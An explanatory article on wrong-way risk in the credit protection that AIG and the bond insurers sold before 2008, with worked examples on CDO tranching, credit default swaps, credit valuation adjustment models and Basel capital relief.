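# Wrong-way risk and the failure of credit protection sold by AIG and the bond insurers

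## How credit protection worked before 2007, and who sold it

Wrong-way risk is the risk that the party that has promised to cover a loss becomes more likely to fail just when the loss occurs. Banks faced it on a large scale in 2007 and 2008. They owned securities backed by American mortgages and had paid other firms to cover the losses if those securities failed. The sellers were the insurance group AIG and a few companies that only insured bonds, and all of them were exposed to the same mortgages.

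The protection buyer pays a fee to the protection seller, which promises to pay for losses on a security called the reference asset. In these deals, the reference asset was usually the safest-looking piece of a security that was connected to houses only through several layers of debt.

### From mortgages to the super-senior tranche

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower whose credit does not meet the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy ordinary American mortgages. According to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008), subprime lending grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it made up 22 percent of all new mortgages. Fannie and Freddie would not buy these loans, so Wall Street banks and others packaged them into bonds.

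To package loans, a bank first moves a large pool of them into a separate legal entity, which keeps their risk apart from the bank's own. The entity then sells claims on the pool, called tranches, in a fixed order of priority. The lowest tranche takes all the losses until nothing is left of it, then the next one up starts to lose, and so on. This ranking makes some claims safer than the loans behind them and others riskier. If every investor held an equal share of the pool instead, each share would be as risky as the average loan.

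Banks then gathered lower-rated tranches from many mortgage bonds into a new pool and sliced that pool in turn. The result is a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security built from a pool of other debts and cut into slices that take losses in a fixed order. CDOs can hold corporate loans or bonds, and at first most did. According to Moody's figures cited by Coval and colleagues, the share of CDOs whose pools consisted of other structured securities rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006. AIG sold its mortgage protection mainly on "multi-sector" CDOs, whose pools mixed subprime mortgage bonds with better residential mortgages, commercial mortgages and other consumer debts.

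The super-senior tranche is the top slice of such a CDO. It ranks above slices that are themselves rated triple-A, so its holder loses nothing until losses have wiped out those slices. A tranche's attachment point is the level of pool losses above which its holder starts to lose money. If the attachment point is 20 percent, holders of the lower tranches absorb losses up to 20 percent of the pool.

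### Why the top slice looked safe

Coval and colleagues explain the arithmetic with two bonds, each of which pays $1 or nothing and has a 10 percent chance of default. A pool of the two bonds backs two $1 claims. The junior claim pays only if neither bond defaults, while the senior claim pays unless both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1 percent chance of default (10 percent of 10 percent) and the junior claim has a 19 percent chance. With a third such bond and a third claim, the most senior claim defaults 0.1 percent of the time and the middle one 2.8 percent, so two of the three $1 claims are safer than any of the bonds.

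All of this assumes that the two bonds default independently. If they always default together, the senior claim fails whenever they do, which is 10 percent of the time, so slicing has made it no safer than either bond. For cases in between, if each bond has a chance *p* of default and the correlation between defaults is ρ, the chance that both default is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), which gives the following values for *p* = 10 percent.

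| Correlation between the two defaults | Junior claim defaults | Senior claim defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two default rates add up to 20 percent in every row, so correlation moves loss from the junior claim to the senior one without changing the average total. Underestimating correlation therefore exposes the senior investor, who paid for safety, to more loss than expected.

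A second round of slicing makes the error much worse. Suppose a CDO holds the middle tranches of forty mortgage pools, each covering losses between 6 and 12 percent of its pool, and the CDO's super-senior tranche attaches at 30 percent. If ten pools lose 12 percent each and the other thirty lose less than 6 percent, ten of the middle tranches are worthless and thirty are intact. The CDO has lost a quarter of its value, and the super-senior holder has lost nothing. If house prices instead fall everywhere and every pool loses 9 percent, each middle tranche loses half its value. The CDO therefore loses half its value too, well past the 30 percent mark, even though no pool has done as badly as the worst ten in the first case. If every pool loses 12 percent, the whole CDO is worthless, while the senior tranches of the original pools have still lost nothing.

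Coval and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated forty pools of a hundred bonds each. They first assumed a 5 percent chance of default over five years and a default correlation of 0.2 within each pool. Under these assumptions, even the middle tranche of the second-round CDO earned a triple-A rating. When they doubled the chance of default to 10 percent, the senior tranches of the original pools lost 0.01 percent of their expected payoff, while the middle tranche of the second-round CDO lost half. Raising the correlation within pools from 0.2 to 0.6, with the default rate unchanged, reduced that middle tranche's expected payoff by a quarter.

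The simulation's parameters don't describe any particular market, so its figures are best read as showing how sensitive the structure is. If anything, the simulation understates the risk of mortgage CDOs, because it treats bonds in different pools as independent. Real subprime pools held loans from similar regions and the same years, and because subprime lending on that scale was new, there was little data for estimating how the loans would behave together.

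### What triple-A meant to a buyer

Few buyers did such calculations. Most relied on the credit rating agencies (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch), which grade debt by how likely it is to default or by how much an investor should expect to lose. Triple-A is the highest grade. Fitch's model for CDOs assumed annual default rates for investment-grade corporate bonds ranging from 0.02 percent for the highest rated to 0.75 percent for the lowest. That range covered ten ratings, so an analyst had to be very sure of the inputs to tell a triple-A security from one rated a few notches lower.

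Ratings partly determined what investors could buy, since many institutions could hold only securities above a certain rating. Issuers wanted their new products rated on the same scale as corporate bonds so that these institutions could buy them. The shared scale also encouraged investors to compare structured products with corporate bonds, a comparison that didn't hold up well. Fitch reported in 2007 that roughly 60 percent of structured products worldwide carried a triple-A rating, against less than 1 percent of corporate issues.

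A rating measures how likely a security is to default, but not whether it would default in good times or bad. A catastrophe bond that defaults if a hurricane hits a particular coast can have the same small chance of default, and the same rating, as a security that defaults only in a deep recession. If the catastrophe bond defaults, it will probably do so in an otherwise ordinary year, while the other security will default when the investor's other assets are also losing value. Senior CDO tranches resemble the second security, because pooling averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers and leaves mainly the risk that they all get into trouble at once. In a paper first drafted in March 2007, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007) called such securities "economic catastrophe bonds" and argued that they paid investors far too little for the risk.

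Whoever sells protection on a super-senior tranche takes over its risk. The seller will collect fees for years and pay nothing, and if it ever has to pay, the economy will be in very bad shape.

### Two contracts for the same risk

Some holders of slices that ranked above triple-A bought protection to hedge, and some banks bought it for capital relief, which reduced the capital they had to hold against the asset. They could choose between a credit default swap and a bond insurance policy. The main source on the swaps is the *June Oversight Report* (2010) by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to review the use of the bank-rescue money. The rules for insurers are in Article 69 of the *New York Insurance Code*.

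| | Credit default swap | Bond insurance policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fee | The protection buyer, usually every quarter | The bond's issuer or its owner |
| What triggers payment | A "credit event" that the contract defines, such as a missed payment or bankruptcy | The issuer's failure to pay interest or principal when due |
| When the seller pays | At once, for the whole loss | On the bond's original schedule, unless the insurer chooses to pay sooner |
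| Reserves under insurance law | None | A contingency reserve, plus capital in proportion to the debt guaranteed |
| Collateral before default | Whatever the two parties agree | Ordinarily none |

Suppose a bank holds $100 million of a bond and buys a swap on it for a fee of 0.1 percent a year, or $25,000 a quarter. If the bond defaults and trades at 40 cents on the dollar, the seller either pays the bank $60 million (cash settlement) or takes the bonds and pays the full $100 million (physical settlement). Most of AIG's CDO swaps called for physical settlement. A swap buyer does not need to own the bond, and can buy it in the market later if it has to deliver it.

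An insurance policy on the same bond pays out much more slowly. If the bond pays 5 percent interest and has twenty years left, the insurer covers the missed $5 million of interest each year as it falls due and repays the $100 million principal at the end. New York State law required policies to rule out faster payment unless the insurer chose it. This protects the insurer from a sudden demand for cash, but it leaves the policyholder dependent on the insurer's survival for two decades.

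The contracts differ most when the bond keeps paying but its market price collapses. The insurer owes nothing. The swap seller owes no settlement either, since no credit event has occurred, but it may have to hand over collateral. Most swaps ran under a standard master agreement from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the derivatives trade body, which had an optional annex on collateral. In the usual version, the parties estimate the current cost of replacing the protection and subtract a threshold, the amount the buyer is willing to leave unsecured. If replacement would cost $15 million and the threshold is $5 million, the buyer can demand $10 million, which is known as a collateral call. The threshold could depend on the seller's credit rating and shrink if the rating fell. The parties did not have to agree on collateral, but the Congressional Oversight Panel reports that,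 by the trade body's own count, 97 percent of credit derivative trades had some collateral arrangement.

The law required bond insurers to set aside a contingency reserve, which they could build up over fifteen years. For investment-grade obligations outside the municipal categories, the reserve had to reach either half the premiums or a set share of the principal guaranteed, whichever was greater. That share was 1 or 1.5 percent, depending on how the loan was secured and how long it ran. An insurer's capital and contingency reserves together also had to equal at least 1/300 of the municipal bonds it guaranteed plus 1/150 of the investment-grade asset-backed securities, the class that included mortgage bonds. At the 1/150 ratio, an insurer guaranteeing $100 billion of asset-backed securities needed at least about $667 million in capital and contingency reserves.

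Insurers also faced limits on single risks. For each asset-backed issue, the lesser of average annual debt service and one-ninth of the unpaid principal could not exceed a tenth of the insurer's capital and reserves. An insurer with a little over $1.1 billion of capital and reserves could therefore guarantee a $1 billion issue. But this limit applied to each issue separately, and the capital rule added up the guarantees in each class, so neither became stricter if an insurer guaranteed thirty CDOs that held much the same mortgages.

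These rules were in force well before the crisis; Justia's *2006 New York Code* (2006) lists the sections on reserves and limits. They applied to every bond insurer licensed in New York, as Assured Guaranty, one of those insurers, later told the Securities and Exchange Commission. Sellers of credit default swaps were not covered, because the same article of the law defined the swaps as something other than insurance.

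Bond insurers could still take part in the swap market under that definition. A separate company could sell the swap, and the insurer could write a policy guaranteeing what that company owed. The law then treated the insurer as if it had guaranteed the reference asset directly, including for reserve requirements.

### The monolines

Bond insurers are called monolines because regulators confined them to this one line of insurance (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The business started in the early 1970s with municipal bonds, the debt of American cities, states and public authorities. A town with a middling credit rating paid for a policy, its bonds took on the insurer's triple-A rating, and investors accepted a lower interest rate. If the saving in interest exceeded the premium, the town saved money. The industry's trade association estimated that bond insurance had saved municipal borrowers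 $40 billion since 1971.

A bond insurer's rating is almost all it has to sell, because a guarantee from a single-A company adds nothing to a double-A bond. The monolines, as these insurers were called, therefore had to keep higher ratings than their customers. Municipal bonds made this fairly easy, since cities seldom default and the insurers collected premiums while paying few claims.

The bond insurers began to guarantee structured securities, including bonds backed by mortgages and credit card debts, in the early 1990s, according to MBIA (2008). MBIA, the largest of them, had written its first municipal guarantees in 1974. By early 2008 the industry had guaranteed nearly $6 trillion of debt over its lifetime. It was still a small part of the insurance business, with less than a third of one percent of all premiums in 2006 (Insurance Journal 2008). A small premium for a large guarantee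 made sense if the insurer expected almost never to pay, and a super-senior tranche seemed as safe to guarantee as any city's debt. But guarantees on mortgage CDOs could all go bad together, because a national fall in house prices would affect every one of them, whereas one city's mismanagement has little to do with another's.

### AIG Financial Products

Unlike the monolines, AIG earned most of its revenue from ordinary life and property insurance. Before its rescue it was the world's largest insurance organisation, with more than $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers. Its credit default swaps were sold by AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary founded in 1987 to deal in derivatives. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke later described the subsidiary as a hedge fund attached to a large and stable insurance company.

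AIG, the parent company, guaranteed everything the subsidiary owed. Standard & Poor's rated AIG triple-A from 1983 until 2005, when only four other financial companies had that rating. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, a triple-A seller could borrow cheaply and had the bargaining power to decide whether it would post collateral, how much, and what would trigger the obligation. A buyer who accepted AIG's terms was in effect relying on the parent's rating instead of cash collateral.

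AIG Financial Products wrote its first credit default swap in 1998, with JP Morgan. It began selling protection on corporate debt in 2000 and on multi-sector CDOs in 2004, taking the super-senior position in these deals. The unit's operating income rose from $131 million in 1994 to $949 million in 2006, but was still a small part of AIG's profits.

AIG Financial Products was thinly supervised. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies but had no authority over Financial Products. In 2000, Congress had exempted credit default swaps from oversight by the main securities and futures regulators. That left the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that supervised savings banks and was responsible for AIG because AIG owned one. Its staff told the Congressional Oversight Panel that the swap book lay outside their authority. The panel was not persuaded that this excused the agency,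 because it thought the agency had the power and the duty to make the parent company cut its risk. But the panel also doubted that better supervision would have prevented the build-up.

Most large dealers in credit default swaps buy about as much protection as they sell and profit from the difference in price. AIG Financial Products sold protection but bought almost none. Its models predicted that none of the securities it covered would have a credit event, so it expected to collect fees until the swaps expired and owe nothing.

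## What wrong-way risk is and how it is calculated

A protection buyer always takes some counterparty risk, the risk that the other party fails before paying what it owes. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology*, part of the international rules for banks, contrasts this with the risk on a loan. A lender loses whenever the borrower fails, but the holder of a swap loses only if the swap has positive value to it when the counterparty fails. Its exposure is the amount it would lose before any recovery. While the reference asset is healthy, the buyer's exposure is small, and it can replace the protection cheaply if the seller fails. The exposure grows as the asset deteriorates.

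Wrong-way risk is counterparty risk that rises with the buyer's exposure to the seller. A contract carries wrong-way risk if the exposure the buyer expects at a future date is larger when the seller is assumed to fail then. If the expected exposure is smaller, the contract carries right-way risk, and if it is unchanged, only ordinary counterparty risk remains. Brigo and Vrins (2016), in *Disentangling wrong-way risk*, make the same distinction according to whether the dependence between exposure and default raises or lowers the cost of counterparty risk.

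The Council on Foreign Relations' *Concentrations of risk, plagued with deadly correlations* gives the example of buying insurance against a fall in the ruble from the Russian government or a Russian bank. The bank owes nothing if the ruble holds its value, so its survival matters to the buyer mainly if the ruble collapses. The bank then owes a great deal in the middle of a Russian crisis, when its own borrowers are in trouble too. Buyers of such insurance faced this problem in 1998.

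Insurance against a *rise* of the ruble, bought from the same bank, would carry right-way risk. The bank would owe money when the ruble was strong, which is more likely when the Russian economy is doing well. The bank's rating and its chance of failing are the same in both contracts. Wrong-way risk therefore depends on both the seller and what it insures against, so a buyer can't detect it from the seller's rating.

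### Specific and general wrong-way risk

The Basel Committee defines two kinds of wrong-way risk. Specific wrong-way risk comes from the nature of the transaction, and general wrong-way risk arises when counterparties' chances of default rise with broad market factors such as interest rates or exchange rates.

The standard example of specific wrong-way risk is a put option that a company sells on its own shares. *Wrong-Way Risk Models* (Vrins, 2016) calls this example self-explanatory. A put gives its owner the right to sell the shares at a fixed price. Suppose the shares trade at $50 and the put's fixed price is $40. If the shares fall to $30, the company owes the owner $10 a share and can probably pay. If the company goes bankrupt and the shares become worthless, it owes $40 a share and cannot pay. A call option sold by the company, which gives its owner the right to buy the shares at a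 fixed price, is a right-way contract because the company owes money on it only when its shares have gone up.

*Counterparty Risk FAQ* (Brigo, 2011) gives an example closer to the general kind. A bank agrees to pay an airline a fixed price for oil and receive the market price. If oil becomes much more expensive, the airline owes the bank money while its higher fuel bill makes it more likely to default. Nothing in the contract refers to the airline's financial health, but the oil price links the two. The Russian bank is a similar case. The Russian government is harder to classify, because its default would help bring the ruble down.

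A careful reader of the contract can spot the put option's problem, but finding general wrong-way risk takes a view of the whole economy. Jon Gregory's textbook, in the section *Portfolio Wrong-way Risk*, treats the general kind as most relevant to a bank's whole portfolio, whereas a bank can often analyse the specific kind one trade at a time. The distinction is not sharp. Under the European Union's capital rule, *Article 291 Wrong-Way Risk*, a bank counts as exposed to the specific kind if it expects its exposure to be high when the counterparty's probability of default is also high. In its current guidelines, *Counterparty credit risk* (2026), the Basel Committee starts from a legal connection between the counterparty and the underlying asset, then asks banks to consider including counterparties that have no such connection but depend heavily on the asset economically. That wider reading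 would fit a seller whose survival depends on the mortgage market, as it did for AIG and the bond insurers.

### One bond and one seller

Suppose an investor owns a $100 million bond that has a 2 percent chance of defaulting within a year. The investor buys protection from a seller that has a 1 percent chance of failing in the same year. Suppose also that the investor recovers nothing from a defaulted bond or a failed seller, and that if both fail, the seller fails before it has paid. Without protection, the expected loss is $2 million. With it, the investor loses money only if the bond defaults and the seller also fails.

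If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 2 percent of 1 percent, or 0.02 percent, and the expected uncovered loss is $20,000. The protection removes 99 percent of the expected loss. If the seller instead fails in a quarter of the cases in which the bond defaults, the chance of both is a quarter of 2 percent, or 0.5 percent. The expected uncovered loss is then $500,000, which is 25 times as large, although the separate chances of the bond defaulting and the seller failing have not changed.

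The change is in the conditional failure probability, which is the chance that the seller fails given that the bond has defaulted. This probability has an upper limit because the chance that both fail cannot exceed the seller's own 1 percent chance of failing. In the worst case, the bond defaults whenever the seller fails, and the seller fails in half of the bond's defaults.

| Share of the bond's defaults in which the seller fails | Chance that both fail | Expected uncovered loss | Correlation between the two defaults |
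|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $0 | −0.01 |
| 1% (independent) | 0.02% | $20,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2% | $200,000 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.5% | $500,000 | 0.34 |
| 50% (the maximum) | 1% | $1,000,000 | 0.70 |

The last column measures correlation as in the earlier two-bond example, but allows for separate probabilities *p* and *q*. It takes the chance that both events happen, subtracts what that chance would be if they were independent, and divides the result by the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*). With a conditional probability of a quarter, this gives (0.005 − 0.0002) ÷ 0.0139, or about 0.34. That correlation goes with a 25-fold increase in expected loss, though many people would call it moderate. Because the two events have different probabilities, their correlation cannot exceed 0.70 here, and it mostly reflects the 97.5 percent of years in which neither event happens.

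In the table, the best right-way case saves the investor $20,000 compared with independence, while the worst wrong-way case costs an extra $980,000. An investor who wrongly assumes independence can therefore be far too optimistic but only slightly too pessimistic.

Concentration is a separate problem from wrong-way risk, though people often mention them together. Suppose the investor splits the $100 million over ten bonds and buys all the protection from one seller, whose failure has nothing to do with the bonds. The expected uncovered loss is still $20,000, but a single failure would leave all ten bonds unprotected at once. Using ten sellers would limit that damage, but it would not remove wrong-way risk. If ten sellers each cover a tenth of the original bond, and each fails in a quarter of the cases in which the bond defaults, the expected uncovered loss is still $500,000. AIG combined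 the two problems. The journalist Gillian Tett, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that banks thought they had spread their credit risk around the system, when most of them had passed large parts of it to AIG.

Sellers can also fail together without any wrong-way risk. Suppose the investor adds a backup seller, which promises to pay if the original seller does not, and both depend on the same computer system. If both fail when that system breaks down and at no other time, and breakdowns are unrelated to the bond, the backup adds no protection and the expected uncovered loss stays at $20,000. Each seller is still as reliable when the bond defaults as at any other time. Suppose instead that each seller fails in a quarter of the bond's defaults, and that once the bond has defaulted, one seller's failure does not change the probability of the other's. Both then fail in a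 sixteenth of the defaults, and the expected loss is $125,000. The backup has cut the expected loss by three quarters, but an investor who multiplied the separate probabilities of the bond's default and each seller's failure would have expected to lose only $200.

### The credit valuation adjustment

A real swap runs for years, and its value changes every day. Banks allow for the chance that the other party won't pay by taking an amount off the swap's value, the credit valuation adjustment (CVA), for which they hold a reserve and, since the crisis, capital. To calculate it, a bank divides the life of the contract into short periods. For each period it multiplies the chance that the counterparty fails then by the exposure it expects in that event and by the share that it would not recover. It then adds up the results:

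CVA = (1 − *R*) × Σ *q*ᵢ × E[*V*ᵢ⁺ | counterparty fails in period *i*]

Here *R* is the fraction that the bank recovers, *q*ᵢ is the chance that the counterparty fails in period *i*, and *V*ᵢ is the value of the contract to the bank in that period, discounted to today. The vertical bar means "given that". The small plus sign replaces negative values with zero, because the bank loses money from the default only if the contract is worth something to it. In that case, it gets back only the fraction *R*. If the bank owes money on the contract, it still has to pay the bankrupt party's liquidators in full. Brigo compares the CVA to the price of an option that expires at a random time, when the counterparty defaults.

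If the exposure and the counterparty's default are independent, the condition makes no difference and the bank can drop it:

Independent CVA = (1 − *R*) × Σ *q*ᵢ × E[*V*ᵢ⁺]

This version is much easier to use because the default probabilities can come from the credit default swap market and the expected exposure from a separate simulation of the contract. But it leaves out the dependence between default and exposure that constitutes wrong-way risk.

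The bond example has a single period, *R* is zero and the seller has a 1 percent chance of failing. The expected exposure over all possible outcomes is 2 percent of $100 million, or $2 million. But the bond defaults in half of the cases in which the seller fails, so the expected exposure given the seller's failure is $50 million. Multiplying each exposure by 1 percent gives expected losses of $20,000 and $500,000, as before. Using the first exposure therefore understates the expected loss by $480,000.

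Even the larger figure may be too low for a swap with years to run, because the seller can fail while the bond is still paying. The buyer then loses the cost of replacing the protection, which would be $30 million if the bond is in trouble by then and a new seller charges that much up front. If this happens in the other half of the seller's failures, it adds 1 percent × 50 percent × $30 million, or $150,000, and brings the total to $650,000.

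So far only the seller can default. The bilateral formula in Brigo and Capponi (2008), *Bilateral counterparty risk valuation with stochastic dynamical models*, also includes the buyer's possible default. This has the opposite effect on the price because a bankrupt buyer would not pay all it owed. Both parties can then agree on a price, but the results can look odd. In the first quarter of 2009, Citigroup reported a gain of $2.5 billion on its derivatives, excluding those with monolines, mainly because the market thought Citigroup itself had become more likely to default.

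Turlakov (2012), in *Wrong-way risk in credit and funding valuation adjustments*, splits the conditional exposure into a crisis part and a normal part. With a government's default as the crisis, the expected exposure given the counterparty's failure is:

P(crisis | failure) × exposure in a crisis + (1 − P(crisis | failure)) × exposure in normal markets

He then writes the conditional probability as a multiple λ of the crisis's ordinary probability. A λ of 1 means the two events are independent. By Bayes' theorem, the same multiple applies in both directions. In the bond example λ is 25, so the seller's failure is 25 times as likely if the bond defaults (25 percent instead of 1), and the bond's default is 25 times as likely if the seller fails (50 percent instead of 2).

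Turlakov applied the method to a ten-year interest rate swap on which a bank pays a fixed rate and receives a floating one, assuming that interest rates jump by five percentage points if the government defaults. The bank's CVA rose from 7.8 to 12.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year. On the opposite swap, a right-way trade, it fell from 2.8 to 2.4. He set λ to 1 in both calculations, which assumes no link between the company's default and the government's, so the changes come from adding a crisis that the ordinary model left out. Under the strict definition this is a correction to the exposure, and a λ above 1 would add wrong-way risk.

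Brigo rejects the idea of multiplying the independent CVA by a standard number, because the right multiplier varies greatly with the type of contract, the volatility of the market and the model. He reports that regulators had proposed something like a standard multiplier. In the bond example, the right multiplier is 10 if the seller fails in a tenth of the bond's defaults and 25 if it fails in a quarter of them.

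### Copula and default-intensity models

To calculate the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) with exposure conditional on the counterparty's default, a bank needs a model of how exposure and default are related. Most models use a copula, a default intensity, or both.

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. The modeller takes each party's default probability as given and chooses only how strongly the defaults are linked. The Gaussian copula, the usual choice, does this with normally distributed random numbers, one for the bond and one for the seller of protection. The seller fails if its number is below −2.33, which happens 1 percent of the time, and the bond defaults if its number is below −2.05, which happens 2 percent of the time. If the two numbers are independent, the seller fails in 1 percent of the bond's defaults. That share rises to about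 5 percent with a correlation of 0.3, about 14 percent with a correlation of 0.6, and 25 percent with a correlation of about 0.77.

The same dependence therefore gives a correlation of 0.77 between the hidden numbers and 0.34 between the defaults, so a reader can't interpret a quoted correlation without knowing which of the two it describes.

Banks also use copulas to link the counterparty's default directly to the exposure. As Vrins describes it, the bank first simulates the contract's value while ignoring default, and records the simulated values at each future date. It then draws from those values, picking high exposures more often in the cases where the counterparty defaults. This is quick because the bank can reuse simulations it already has. Brigo and Vrins object that the method has no sound mathematical basis and can produce prices that would allow a riskless profit.

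A default intensity is the rate at which a firm is likely to default at a given moment, if it has survived until then. It moves up and down at random, much like the market price of protection on the firm. The modeller links these movements to those of the exposure, so that the counterparty becomes more likely to default as it owes more. Brigo and Vrins consider these models sounder, but slow to run and hard to use in practice.

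The two approaches can produce very different results because an intensity changes only the chance of default, and a separate random draw still determines whether the firm defaults. Suppose nine years in ten are good and one is bad. In a good year the seller has a 0.5 percent chance of failing and the bond a 1 percent chance of defaulting. In a bad year those chances rise to 5.5 and 11 percent. The averages are still 1 and 2 percent, and the two risks always rise and fall together. Yet the seller fails in only about 3 percent of the bond's defaults, and the expected uncovered loss is $65,000.

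For bad years to produce a one-in-four chance that the seller fails when the bond defaults, those years have to be very severe. For example, a crisis might come once in 25 years, with half of all such bonds defaulting and a quarter of all such sellers failing, and no failures in any other year. A default intensity that changes gradually will rarely produce such a crisis, although some models let the intensity jump. A copula lets the modeller make the failures as dependent on each other as they like without explaining what connects them.

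Vrins compared the approaches on stylised interest rate contracts and found that correlation had a much larger effect in the copula model than in the intensity models. A third method, which models the counterparty's survival probability directly, gave results closer to the copula's. Two banks using different models could therefore arrive at quite different adjustments from the same default probabilities and stated correlation.

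The Gaussian copula uses a constant correlation. According to *Arbitrage-free pricing of CVA for cross-currency swap with wrong-way risk* (2021), models of this kind miss wrong-way risk in extreme events because they have no tail dependence, which means that two events stay linked however rare they become. If the correlation between the hidden numbers stays at 0.77 and the bond and the seller each have a 1 percent chance of failure, the seller fails in about a third of the bond's defaults. If each chance is 0.01 percent, that share falls to about 15 percent, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the events become rarer. The model therefore makes the link weakest for the safest-looking assets and sellers, where both probabilities are tiny.

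### What the models show for swaps on credit

Gregory's textbook, in the section *Wrong-way Risk and Credit Derivatives*, describes credit derivatives as an entire asset class of wrong-way risk. A firm that buys protection against one company's default from another company may not be paid in full if both default, and this risk increases the more closely the two companies' credit quality is connected.

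Brigo and Capponi measured the effect with a model that combines both approaches. Each of the three parties (buyer, seller and reference company) has its own randomly moving default intensity, and a copula links the random draws that trigger their defaults. They kept the three intensities independent, on the grounds that correlated credit spreads (the extra yearly return investors demand for a firm's default risk) have much less effect on joint defaults than correlated triggers do. They modeled a five-year swap without collateral. Protection on the reference company cost about 2.5 percent a year, protection on the seller would have cost about 1.2 percent, and the buyer had almost no risk of default.

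The adjustment for the protection buyer tended to rise with the correlation between the seller and the reference company. It also depended on the volatility of the reference company's credit spread, which most models of the time ignored. The industry's CDO models used a copula to link defaults but usually assumed that credit spreads followed a known path.

A model that holds default rates constant can show no wrong-way risk even when the two defaults are as dependent as they can be. Suppose the bond defaults at a constant rate of 2 percent a year and the seller at 1 percent, and a copula makes their default times perfectly dependent. Any draw that makes the bond default after ten years then makes the seller fail after exactly twenty. The bond always defaults first, so the seller always pays and the buyer loses nothing. If the default rates instead move at random, the seller sometimes fails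 first, and the protection may by then be expensive to replace.

### Why past data say little

To calculate the conditional probability with any of these models, a modeller has to put in the strength of the dependence, and there is very little history to estimate it from. Brigo points out that a firm defaults only once, so nobody can observe how often a particular seller fails, let alone how often it fails together with a particular bond.

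Suppose an investor has watched the bond and its seller, or close substitutes for them, for twenty years and has never seen both fail in the same year. The chance of seeing no joint failure in that time is 99.6 percent if the failures are independent, and still about 90 percent if the seller fails in a quarter of the bond's defaults. The record therefore hardly helps the investor choose between the first assumption, which implies an expected loss of $20,000, and the second, which implies $500,000. Watching more pairs of bonds and sellers adds limited information because they are all exposed to the same economy. Even a hundred pairs observed through twenty calm years provide almost no evidence about how often both would fail in a crisis.

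Market prices can rarely fill the gap, because many counterparties have no actively traded swaps or bonds, and hardly any traded product can be used to work out the link between one company's default and, say, the price of oil. Brigo falls back on the historical correlation between credit spreads and the other prices involved, which he thinks is better than no idea at all. Turlakov found such correlations unstable, and notes that the one between credit spreads and government interest rates even changes sign over the business cycle. He thinks daily correlations can describe the middle of the distribution but not its tails, and he calls it nearly impossible to calibrate any model of wrong-way risk for a large and varied portfolio.

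Historical data can also be a poor guide when conditions have changed. The data seemed to show that US house prices rarely fall nationwide. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that for much of the period covered, banks did not operate across state lines. A slump in Kansas hit Kansas banks hard, but having separate banks also tended to keep housing markets from moving together. By the 2000s that separation had largely gone, and prices were rising together in several regions, which should have made a joint fall look more likely.

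According to the Basel Committee's 2026 guidelines, banks' common exposure measures still often leave out general wrong-way risk and show little danger from heavily indebted funds that have posted plenty of collateral. Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm, defaulted after sudden price moves in a few related technology stocks led to a collateral call that it could not meet. The forecast exposure to Archegos was less than a tenth of the losses that followed. The Committee attributes much of that error to the difficulty of selling such large positions, so the error does not measure wrong-way risk alone, but it shows how far a model fitted to ordinary markets can underestimate losses. The Committee says banks may need to invent scenarios where the historical data contain no severe crisis.

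Turlakov's practical method also relies on judgement. He suggests that a trader or risk manager rate each counterparty's wrong-way risk as low, medium or high and assign it a λ of 1, 10 or 100. In the bond example, a low rating gives an expected loss of $20,000 and a medium rating gives $200,000. A high rating is impossible in that example because any λ above 50 would push the chance of a joint failure above 1 percent.

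## Why banks counted the protection at full value

The capital rules in force before 2008 let a bank treat a protected loan as if it had lent the money to the seller of the protection. They did not require the bank to estimate how likely that seller was to fail in a mortgage crisis. A bank that bought protection from an eligible seller could therefore hold less capital. If it kept the asset on its trading book, it could also show less risk in its internal reports and record a profit immediately.

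### Capital relief from AIG

Under the first Basel accord, from 1988, a bank needed capital of at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A corporate loan had a weight of 100 percent, a residential mortgage usually 50 percent, and a claim on another bank in a developed country 20 percent. A bank with $100 million of each therefore needed $8 million of capital for the corporate loans, $4 million for the mortgages and $1.6 million for the claims on banks.

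If a bank bought protection on its loans from another bank, it could use the seller's risk weight instead of the borrower's. AIG Financial Products sold this protection through Banque AIG, its European banking subsidiary. A swap from Banque AIG reduced the capital charge on $100 million of corporate loans from $8 million to $1.6 million, and the charge on the same amount of mortgages from $4 million to $1.6 million.

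In an internal AIG memorandum, *Regulatory Capital Transactions*, Habayeb (2008) explains why European banks wanted these swaps. The old capital rules did not distinguish between the risky and safe slices of a loan pool, so a bank had to hold capital even against a super-senior slice that would lose money only in a catastrophe. On the corporate loan pools that AIG covered, it would pay only after losses exceeded an average of 24.7 percent of the pool (the attachment point), while past losses had been about 0.01 percent.

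Suppose a bank has a $1 billion pool of corporate loans and buys a swap that protects it against all losses beyond the first 25 percent. The swap cuts the capital the bank needs against the protected $750 million slice from $60 million to $12 million. In December 2007 AIG charged Hypo Real Estate, a German property lender, 0.3 percent a year for one such swap. At that price the bank in the example pays $2.25 million a year, which is in effect 4.7 percent a year on the $48 million of capital the swap frees. The swap does very little as insurance, because if losses stay at their past rate, the pool loses about $100,000 a year, all of which falls on the $250 million slice the bank has kept.

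At the end of 2007, AIG's capital-relief swaps covered $230 billion of corporate loans and $149 billion of residential mortgages, or $379 billion in all. AIG's whole swap business had grown from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007, according to Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission figures cited in ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). The capital-relief swaps made up about 70 percent of the 2007 total. At the standard risk weights, they would have lowered the buyers' required capital by about $18 billion.

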